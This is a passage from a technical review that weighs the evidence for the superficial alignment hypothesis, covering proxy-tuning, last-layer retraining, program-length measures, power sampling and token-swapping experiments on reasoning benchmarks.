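A larger guide could still provide a clean test if its tuning were unrelated to the questions. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B only to write poems from their titles, and it then followed other kinds of instruction, such as requests for recipes. It won about 23 per cent of comparisons with an instruction-tuned version, nearly as many as the base model steered by the three rules. Training on chess games brought no improvement, so the effect depended on the data. These experiments changed the model's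 weights, but a guide tuned on poetry could also steer a larger base model. If the steered model then wrote good recipes, they probably wouldn't have come from the guide's tuning.

### What each outcome would support

Most published experiments lack such controls, but readers can usually compare the steered model with its guide and with a directly tuned model. In many cases, the steered model performs better than its guide but worse than the directly tuned model. For example, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to steer Qwen2.5-32B. The steered model beat both the guide and the unsteered Qwen2.5-32B on all six benchmarks, but closed only 45 per cent of the gap to one directly tuned model and 30 per cent to a stronger one.

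The examples below, from Liu and colleagues, give the scores of the guide, the steered model and the tuned model, in that order. On ToxiGen, a lower score is better.

| Outcome | Example | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't beat the guide or match direct tuning | CodexEval, 13B: 68.9, 65.7, 78.6 | The guide's training could explain the whole gain. This is no support for the hypothesis and weak evidence against it. |
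| Doesn't beat the guide but matches direct tuning | ToxiGen, 70B: 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | The small tuned model is enough for the task, so the score does not show what the large base model contributed. |
| Beats the guide but falls short of direct tuning | GSM8K with the mathematics guide, 70B: 40.6, 53.9, 67.9 | The base model contributed something. Direct tuning may have taught the rest, or steering may have failed to bring it out. |
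| Beats the guide and matches direct tuning | TriviaQA, 70B: 55.8, 62.7, 63.1 | This is the best support for the hypothesis, provided that the guide's tuning did not supply the content. |

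## How much does alignment add when the addition is measured directly?

Scores from steered models leave it unclear how much the guide contributed. Two research groups have tried to measure the effect of tuning more directly. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of a base model. For Llama-2, this recovered a little over half of the tuned model's gain in arithmetic. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted the bits needed to adapt a base model. Some large gains took less than a kilobyte, but under their counting rules a typical proxy-tuning experiment takes about 28 gigabytes.

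### Retraining only the last layer

The layers of a language model turn the text so far, $x_t$, into a list of numbers $f(x_t)$. A final matrix $W$, the linear head, turns that list into logits. Chen and colleagues froze every layer of the base model and added a trainable correction $\Delta W$ to its head:

$$\text{logits} = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x_t)$$

They then trained the correction to imitate the tuned model on the same text. If $P^a_t$ is the tuned model's distribution at position $t$ and $P^b_t$ is the corrected base model's, training minimises

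$$\sum_t D_{KL}\left(P^a_t \,\|\, P^b_t\right)$$

The head is trained only on the tuned model's predictions, which is meant to keep it from learning anything the tuned model doesn't know. Because the head changes which token is chosen but not how the layers process the text, Chen and colleagues call whatever it can learn this way superficial and the rest deep.

The training questions came from GSM8K, ToxiGen, TruthfulQA and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. On separate questions from the same four sets, the scores in per cent were:

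| | GSM8K | ToxiGen (toxic) | AdvBench (harmful) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 77 | 66 | 34 |
| 7B base, new head | 14.0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| 7B tuned | 23.0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 85 | 80 | 23 |
| 13B base, new head | 22.6 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 13B tuned | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 71 |

The new head removed all the toxic and harmful responses. Averaged over the two model sizes, it closed 58 per cent of the gap on GSM8K and a reported 78 per cent on TruthfulQA, though the rounded TruthfulQA scores give about 80. The TruthfulQA test had only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to five points.

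Liu and colleagues' GSM8K scores for the 13-billion-parameter base and tuned models match those in the new-head study, so their proxy-tuning results can be compared with the new head's. Proxy-tuning with a 7-billion-parameter guide closed 77 per cent of the gap between the base and tuned models, and the new head closed 62 per cent. Retraining a single layer therefore produced most of the gain that proxy-tuning got from two extra networks, although the layer had the advantage of training on 1,000 GSM8K questions.

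The same advantage affects the comparison with LIMA. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on LIMA's general examples raised its GSM8K score to only 11.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute the head's better result to its fuller coverage of superficial knowledge, but LIMA's examples were not drawn from the benchmarks.

The head also closed less of the GSM8K gap in other model families, with 25 per cent for Mistral 7B and 38 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It still closed about 74 per cent of the TruthfulQA gap for both. The 58 per cent figure is therefore specific to Llama-2, whose base models started with very low zero-shot scores.

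### A linear layer that steers

A head trained for one model does not fit another, because their internal numbers have different meanings. To get around this, Chen and colleagues trained a second linear layer that takes the base model's own top logits and predicts the logit offset:

$$\text{offset}_t = W_{\text{trans}} \cdot \text{topk}(\text{base logits}_t)$$

Here topk sets all but the $k$ highest logits to zero. The layer was trained on Llama-2 7B and its chat version, then attached to the 13B base model. This is decoding-time steering, as in proxy-tuning, but it doesn't require running smaller models alongside the large one.

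With this layer, the larger model's GSM8K score rose from 6.6 to 16.8 per cent and its TruthfulQA score from 23 to 55. The GSM8K gain was 10.2 points, compared with 7.4 when the same layer steered the 7-billion-parameter model. The layer cannot do the arithmetic for a new problem, so the larger gain probably came from the larger base model's ability. This is good evidence for the hypothesis. However, the layer closed only 40 per cent of the larger model's gap on GSM8K, about half of what proxy-tuning closed.

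### Where the difference lies within an answer

Chen and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the tuned model at each position in 100 test responses. The base model differed most from the tuned model in roughly the first ten tokens, as Lin and colleagues had found. The new head brought the divergence at those positions close to zero. It removed less of the divergence at later positions, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of deeper knowledge.

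Divergence also peaks early after other kinds of tuning. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), a model trained on preferences differed most from its starting model at the beginning of a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports the same pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, along with a small second rise near the end, where models format their answers and stop. Individual responses varied widely, with high divergence at scattered positions throughout.

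A large divergence at the start can have little effect on whether the answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Gemma 4 31B to begin its GSM8K solutions with each of its 20 most likely first tokens. The base model's accuracy fell from 70 per cent with the most likely token to 55 per cent with the twentieth. The tuned model put nearly all its probability on one first token but solved about as many problems with any of the others, so its accuracy evidently did not depend on starting with that token.

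Two of Chen and colleagues' examples show errors that remained after the head was retrained. In one, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at \$68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at \$80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at \$55 a dozen. The Llama-2 base model added the three prices and answered \$203. With the retrained head, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them to get \$894. The tuned model gave the correct total, \$694.

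Chen and colleagues conclude that addition requires a kind of integration that a linear head cannot provide. One wrong digit is weak evidence for this, since any model can make an occasional error. The other example, which asks how far a man runs each week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, fits their explanation better. The model with the new head left out the "three times a week" and answered 180 metres, while the tuned model answered 540.

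The remaining gap does not measure what the base model lacked, however. As with proxy-tuning, the method may simply be poor at eliciting arithmetic.

### Is the last layer superficial?

The definition assumes that a linear head can only change the style of the output. Llama-2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents each position by 4,096 numbers, so its head has about 131 million trainable parameters. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that LoRA adapters trained on random text could memorise about 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At 2 bits, a head of this size would have room for about 33 megabytes, so it is hardly too small to hold facts. The estimate is rough because they tested adapters in much smaller models, and it does not show that the head stored any information.

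The head also works on the output of all the other layers, which may contain information that the base model doesn't use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models could judge the truth of statements with and without negation. Linear classifiers trained on the models' internal states identified true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this. Tuning corrected those answers. Retraining only the head might also turn a false answer into a true one. The knowledge would still come from pretraining, as the hypothesis claims, but the change would go beyond style.

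Chen and colleagues' definition may also exclude changes that are shallow in other respects. Laubrock studied how tuning changed models' judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a text. In the two models with published checkpoints from each stage of tuning, the change came from weights in the early layers. The models' representation of the text remained largely intact, which Laubrock considers mostly consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the change would be deep under Chen and colleagues' definition, because it happened far from the last layer.

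Even a change in the late layers may depend on changes earlier in the network. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) therefore recommends testing a tuned model's late layers on the base model's earlier output as well as on the tuned model's own. Chen and colleagues' head passes this test by design, since they trained it on the base model's output. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to the definition more broadly, because they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can extract.

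### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ignore where a change occurs and ask how much information it takes to specify. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score. For a task $T$, a target $\delta$ and a pretrained model with weights $\theta$, it is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \left\{ \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \right\}$$

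The program $P$ can use the pretrained model without the model counting toward the program's length. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once the model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a cut-off for how short the program must be or how high it must score.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general. But the shortest program can't be longer than any other program that reaches the target, so each successful adaptation gives an upper bound on its length. Three kinds of program were tested, containing a prompt, a set of training examples or the weights of an adapter. Each program's measured length includes the Python script and all the data and weights it uses, except the pretrained model and standard software libraries. It doesn't account for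 the work of finding the program.

Each adapter weight counts as 16 bits, except in one variant that learns its own precision. Text takes less space because the program stores it compressed using the pretrained model. A token the model gives a probability of one in eight takes three bits, and a token it considers nearly certain takes almost none. Worked examples that resemble the model's own predictions therefore add little to the program's length.

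The experiments used SmolLM3 3B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which checks whether responses obey rules such as avoiding commas. These are some of the results:

| Pretrained model | Task | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
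| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits (0.5 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 68.5% | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |

Without adaptation, Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On GSM8K, none of the pretrained models scored above 29.6 per cent by itself. The half-kilobyte programs must consist mostly of code, since even a script that trains on examples takes 2,832 bits before the examples are added. Olmo 3 32B's score of 72.2 per cent is therefore very strong evidence that the pretrained model could already do most of this arithmetic.

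The last three rows of the table, which give the best scores any program reached with the two smaller models, support the hypothesis less well. The SmolLM3 program is as large as the model itself, so the pretrained weights did not make the program for that score any smaller. A shorter program may exist, but the search did not find one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, as Chen and colleagues had done with other models. The resulting program was longer and less accurate than the best ones. At 16 bits per number, the output layer of Llama-2 7B would take up 262 megabytes. By this measure, retraining the output layer is a poor candidate for a superficial change, even though it changes only one layer.

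### What post-training does to program length

Post-training, the developers' own tuning, greatly shortened the program needed for a high score. For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. That is 1.25 kilobytes, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as "less than a kilobyte". Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program 500 times as long to reach its best GSM8K score.

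But the small figure doesn't measure how much tuning added, because the program's length excludes the tuned model's weights, including everything the model learned in tuning. The program became shorter at least partly because tuning had already put into the weights what the longer program had to supply. The relevant figure for the hypothesis is the length of the program the pretrained model needs to match the tuned one.

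The tuned models also reached higher scores. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent, and its best IFEval score from 49.6 to 70.5. No program in the search brought the pretrained model to those levels. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the developers' tuning data included training material for both tests, which could explain part of the effect. SmolLM3's tuning used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, far more than any of the researchers' own adaptation datasets contained.

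### The guide as part of the program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test proxy-tuning, but their rules show how to count it. Only the model being adapted is free, so the program has to include the 14 gigabytes of a 7-billion-parameter guide and another 14 for its untuned twin. For the Llama-2 70B base model, the comparison on GSM8K looks like this:

| Program | Approximate size | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
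| Eight worked examples in the prompt | a few kilobytes | 56.8% |
| Guide alone | 14 gigabytes | 23.0% |
| Guide and its untuned twin, steering the base model | 28 gigabytes | 32.0% |
| Tuned 70B model | 140 gigabytes | 51.8% |

The first score comes from Meta's report and the others from Liu and colleagues. The prompt is millions of times shorter than the proxy-tuning program and scores much higher, so proxy-tuning adds nothing to the case for a short program here.

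The result is even less favourable for the 13-billion-parameter model. Its tuned version takes up about 26 gigabytes, less than the guide and its twin together. A program could reach a higher GSM8K score in less space by loading only the tuned model.

None of this counts against the hypothesis, because a long program sets only an upper limit on the length needed. The guide's useful contribution might fit into far less space. For example, if the small untuned model were also excluded from the program's length, the program would need to store only the difference between that model and the guide, perhaps as a compact adapter. Measuring how far that difference can shrink before steering stops working would make proxy-tuning much more informative.

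Nudging needs no untuned twin, but its guide still counts in full. The guide's insertions depend on the question, so a fair count has to include whatever the guide uses to select them. Counting only the inserted tokens would give under 500 bits per answer, because the Llama-2 guide supplied about 31 tokens in a 200-token answer and identifying one of 32,000 tokens takes at most 15 bits. However, an entire answer can fit in that many bits, since a whole number below 1,000 takes only ten.

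### More examples and new facts

The scaling study by Raghavendra and colleagues seems to conflict with these short programs. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that require several steps. In each case accuracy $P$ rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

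If $b$ were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. This relationship held over the range Raghavendra and colleagues tested, but it can't continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. Larger models gained more from additional data. The researchers found a similar trend on GSM1k, a newer set of problems that the models were less likely to have seen in pretraining.

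They argue that reasoning drove the improvement, since the total number of mistakes on mathematics problems correlated more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$) than with formatting errors (0.93). That difference is small and depends on GPT-4o's classification of the errors. It was larger for multi-step questions (0.99 versus 0.83).

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should specify a target score. A pretrained model may need little information to reach a good score and far more to reach an excellent one. Olmo 3 32B, for example, reached 72.2 per cent on GSM8K with a 4,358-bit program, and a program 275 times as long added only 6.2 points. This reply removes the contradiction but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because without an agreed cut-off, almost any version of it is compatible with continued improvement from more data.

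*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) later tested an even smaller update. It used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 parameters (26 bytes) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised the model's GSM8K score from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters raised it to 83 per cent. The model had already been tuned before the experiment, so the 26 bytes are not the full update from a base model. Part of the gain may also reflect the test's format, because the same model scored 88.2 per cent before this training in the paper's second set of experiments.

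Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning can add facts. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's training and wrote a question about each that required an additional step, such as naming the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. They tested the Llama-3 8B base model and a version they had fine-tuned on questions of this type, using older facts. The scores in per cent were:

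| | No new information | After fine-tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Fine-tuned for multi-step questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Fine-tuning on the events clearly added usable knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that earlier training in reasoning helps a model learn new facts. The scores give little support to this for facts learned by fine-tuning, where the base model gained 25 points and the reasoning-trained model gained 28. The advantage is clearer when the event is in the prompt, where the base model gained 22 points and the reasoning-trained model gained 44.

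Fine-tuning can add facts, but this does not show that ordinary alignment adds many. How much a model absorbs depends partly on the type of tuning. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in training data and tuned the same adapter in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the secret information. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely produced the right digits by chance and so was never rewarded for them.

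## Does the test hold for models trained to reason?

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, like chat tuning, changes only a small share of the tokens a model chooses. A base model can nearly match the tuned model's score on competition mathematics if the tuned model supplies about one token in 25. But some of those tokens determine whether the model checks a result or what it tries next, and inserting them by fixed rules has made the base model perform worse. The experiments give more support to the claim that ability comes from pretraining than to the claim that tuning teaches only style.

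### Sharpening or new ability?

Reasoning is the hard case for the superficial alignment hypothesis because the gains from training are large and the answers must be correct, whatever their style. In *Sparse but Critical*, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen2.5-32B base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 8 to 45 per cent.

Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning improves reasoning. Some think it sharpens the base model's distribution, so that correct solutions the model already writes occasionally become more likely. Others think it teaches the model to solve problems it could not solve before. The first view fits the superficial alignment hypothesis better, because the ability would then come from pretraining.

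The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If an experimenter samples $n$ attempts and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5 per cent and a pass@4 of 45 per cent. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) cites studies in which tuned models did better on the first attempt but base models overtook them when $k$, the number of attempts allowed, was large. This suggests that tuning mainly made models more reliable at producing solutions they could already reach.

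With large values of $k$, however, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 23 per cent chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 256 attempts.

### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, a decoder should be able to do the same without any tuning. Karan and Du designed power sampling to test this. It aims to draw whole responses in proportion to the base model's own probability raised to a power $\alpha$ above one:

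$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 4$, the value that worked best, a response twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely. The resulting distribution is also a tilted distribution, with the base model's own log-probability as the reward and $\alpha - 1$ as the weight. The method uses no guide, reward model or answer key.

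Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ also raises probabilities to the power $\alpha$, but it does so one token at a time, and the result is different. Suppose that every response has two tokens. The opening "The" has only one possible continuation, and that response has a probability of 0.4. The opening "What" has three possible continuations, and each of those responses has a probability of 0.2. The chances of each opening are:

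| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature, $\alpha = 4$ | Power sampling, $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| "What" | 60% | 84% | 16% |

Low temperature raises the probability of each opening word to the fourth power, which gives "The" a weight of $0.4^4$ and "What" a weight of $0.6^4$, making "What" even more likely. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power before adding them up, which gives "The" a weight of $0.4^4 = 0.0256$ and "What" a weight of $3 \times 0.2^4 = 0.0048$. "The" is now the more likely opening because it leads to the single most likely response.

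Karan and Du argue that power sampling helps with reasoning. A step can look likely because it has many possible continuations, even if none of them is very likely by itself. Power sampling takes those continuations into account before choosing the step.

As with emulated fine-tuning, the sum over all possible responses is infeasible to compute. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that needs only the ratio of two probabilities. It builds a response like this:

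1. The base model, at a temperature of $1/\alpha$, adds a block of 192 tokens to the text so far.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text, and the base model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The sampler accepts or rejects the rewrite, depending on how its probability compares with that of the current text.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the sampler moves on to the next block.

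If $y$ is the current text, $y'$ is the rewrite, $p$ is the base model's probability and $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ from $y$, the probability of accepting the rewrite is

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

The $q$ terms correct for the base model proposing some rewrites more often than others. If the rewrites came from ordinary sampling, the fraction would reduce to $(p(y')/p(y))^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha = 4$, the sampler would accept every rewrite that was more likely than the current text, and one in eight of those half as likely.

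With enough rounds, the samples follow the power distribution. But ten rounds may be too few, and Karan and Du warn that the number required can grow exponentially in bad cases. The sampler generates about $NT^2/4B$ tokens for a response of length $T$, with $N$ rounds per block of length $B$. At the average length of 679 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, that is 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Doubling the response length would roughly quadruple the number of tokens generated.

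### Results without a tuned model

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same problem against one another. The tuned models had trained on problems from the same collection as MATH500. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The scores in per cent were:

| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Tuned |
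|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling closed 87 per cent of the gap between the base and tuned versions of the first model, and 86 per cent for the second. Low temperature alone closed 67 and 54 per cent, without the extra tokens that power sampling generates. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning therefore comes from comparing the tuned model with a base model sampled at too high a temperature.

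Power sampling scored higher than both tuned models on HumanEval, a programming test, but those models had been tuned only on mathematics. Its largest lead, almost 60 points, was on the same test with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but that comparison was with a failed training run, in which reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct was also not a true base model.

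The Qwen results are still cleaner evidence for the hypothesis than proxy-tuning, because no tuned model contributed to the answers. Hewitt and colleagues' warning about instruction data in pretraining also applies here, but it concerns where the base model got its ability. The experiment shows that the ability existed before reinforcement learning.

Power sampling also kept the variety of the base model's responses. With several attempts at each MATH500 problem, it solved more of them than the model tuned with GRPO, whose responses clustered where the base model's probabilities were highest.

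### A test on harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on AIME, using the same power, number of blocks and number of rounds. They trained their own tuned models with GRPO, starting directly from the base models, and limited every method to 8,192 tokens. The scores in per cent were:

| | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Tuned |
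|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.33 | 9.6 | 13.75 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling beat greedy decoding in only one of the four comparisons, by less than half a point. With 30 problems a year and a single greedy run, that difference is too small to be meaningful. The tuned models scored 5.8 to 13.6 points higher than power sampling.

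Power sampling did help on MATH-500, which Karan and Du also used. It raised the scores of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but closed only 18 to 27 per cent of the gap to their tuned versions. Karan and Du, who reported 86 and 87 per cent, started from a lower baseline. Zhang, Lu and colleagues sampled the base models at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat, and their tuned models were also stronger. Their tuned Qwen3-4B scored 84.4 per cent, compared with 78.5 for the better of Karan and Du's two tuned Qwen models.

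On MATH-500, power sampling made the Qwen3-4B base model more reliable without expanding the range of problems it could solve. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling. Only two of the 400 were problems it had missed with ordinary sampling.

The AIME result could reflect a weakness in the sampler rather than a limit on what the base model can do. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it can have a high probability even when it is useless. Ten rounds per block may also be too few for long solutions. At least with this sampler, a high probability under the base model is a poor guide to correctness on hard problems.

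Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite two other critical results from 2026. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss found that best-of-n sampling recovers most of power sampling's gains, and Yang, Sun and Ma found that sharpening can lower accuracy when a majority vote picks the final answer.

### Swapping tokens in both directions

The base model generates less of the output in token swapping than in power sampling, because a tuned model supplies some of the tokens. *Sparse but Critical* describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it tuned by reinforcement learning. One was tuned with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative method, and the other with DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the base model.

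At each position, the experimenters measured how far apart the base and tuned models were. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and never exceeds $\log 2$. It was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions with DAPO and more than 98 per cent with SimpleRL.

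In the forward test, the base model generated the solution, but the tuned model supplied the token wherever the divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold. The reverse test swapped the two models' roles. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the share of tokens that changed in brackets.

| | Base | Tuned | Base with tuned model's tokens | Tuned with base model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
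| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2 | 25.5 | over 25 (3.9%) | under 8.3 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8.2 | 44.8 | over 44 (7.8%) | under 8.5 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3 | 12.7 | over 14 (1.5%) | under 4 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5.0 | 32.0 | over 33 (6.5%) | under 4.5 (9.9%) |

The forward test shows that the base model can produce most of a good solution if the tuned model helps at the right points. The reverse test shows that the tuned model's performance also depends on those points. Both effects grew gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token explains the gain.

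Even when only a small share of tokens is swapped, the number can be large. The best DAPO result took about 280 swaps per response, while the SimpleRL result on the same test took 38. As with nudging, the count of inserted tokens also excludes whatever the tuned model used to select them.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran a similar forward test with a simpler rule. Their decoder compares the base and tuned models' most likely next tokens. If they differ, it uses the tuned model's token, and otherwise it samples from the base model. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for the tuned model. The tuned model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, and the decoder recovered 90.5 per cent of the tuned model's gain over the base model (95 per cent confidence interval 77 to 109).

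The swaps also nearly doubled the average solution length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The base model wrote almost all of the extra text, but it would usually have stopped much sooner without the tuned model.

### What kinds of token make the difference?

All 1,920 AIME solutions from this decoder began with "Alright", the tuned model's usual first word. To test how much this opening mattered, Zhang, Lu and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and then generate the rest without steering. In a control, they replaced the tuned model's token with the base model's own most likely token at every later disagreement.

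| | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with its own top token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model with the tuned model's tokens | 18.4% |
| Tuned model | 19.3% |

One word recovered 35 per cent of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it presumably led the base model towards a kind of careful working found in its pretraining data. This fits LIMA's version of the hypothesis. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6 per cent, and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs.

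The later swaps contributed more, raising the score 5.2 points above the score with the opening alone. The control recovered only 1.5 of those points, so most of the benefit came from the tuned model's particular choices.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues then examined 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The solutions contained 9,099 swaps that changed the text, about 239 each. Almost three-quarters were ordinary changes of content words, including paraphrases. Another 11.8 per cent involved formatting, 4.8 per cent first-person pronouns and 2.2 per cent numbers. Opening and pause words, such as "Alright" and "Wait", made up only 2.1 per cent.

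A few of the swaps clearly changed the direction of the argument. The tuned model replaced "So" with "Wait" 20 times and with "But" another 20 times. In one solution, after the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, the tuned model inserted "Wait", and the text then turned to whether anything had been counted twice.

However, the counts do not measure how much of the gain came from such moments. Someone judging the 9,099 swaps by eye might well call most of them stylistic. *Sparse but Critical* also reports that many swapped tokens look interchangeable to a human reader, yet replacing them still lowers accuracy. A few decisions may account for most of the gain, with the paraphrases unnecessary but harmless. Or the paraphrases may matter too, because they keep the base model in a writing style in which it reasons better.

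An experiment with fixed rules offers some evidence for the importance of decisions. If words such as "Wait" helped by setting a reflective tone, inserting them at regular places should help as well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried this on the same 120 problems:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| "Wait" in place of a section heading after a formula | 4.5% |
| "Re", the start of words such as "Recheck", by a similar rule | 4.3% |
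| Both rules | 2.3% |
| "Re" made more likely throughout | 8.5% |

Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. The word helps only when there is something to check, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the tuned model uses "Wait" almost six times per response.

Hewitt and colleagues had more success with fixed rules on general requests, where three were enough to make a base model answer fairly well. That contrast is probably the clearest sign that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions. However, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested only a few rules, and none learned from data, so better ones may exist.

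It seems easier to predict where a tuned model will differ most from its base model than to choose the right words there. Given one such position and one ordinary position from an AIME solution, a classifier that used only the base model's confidence and the position in the text ranked the two correctly at least 96.9 per cent of the time. This supports the assumption behind nudging that a base model has low confidence where tuning matters. But the base model's top choice at those positions added little, so choosing the words still required the tuned model.

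### How unusual are the tuned model's choices?

The tuned model usually chose a word that the base model already ranked highly. According to *Sparse but Critical*, at positions where the two models' predictions diverged strongly, the tuned model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time with DAPO and more than 90 per cent with SimpleRL. The base model gave a probability below 1 per cent to only about 5 per cent of the DAPO model's choices and to almost none of the SimpleRL model's.

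Most of these tokens would therefore count as marginal or unshifted under Lin and colleagues' cut-off. The two models would appear to hardly differ under this method, even though swapping the tokens can multiply the AIME score by five.

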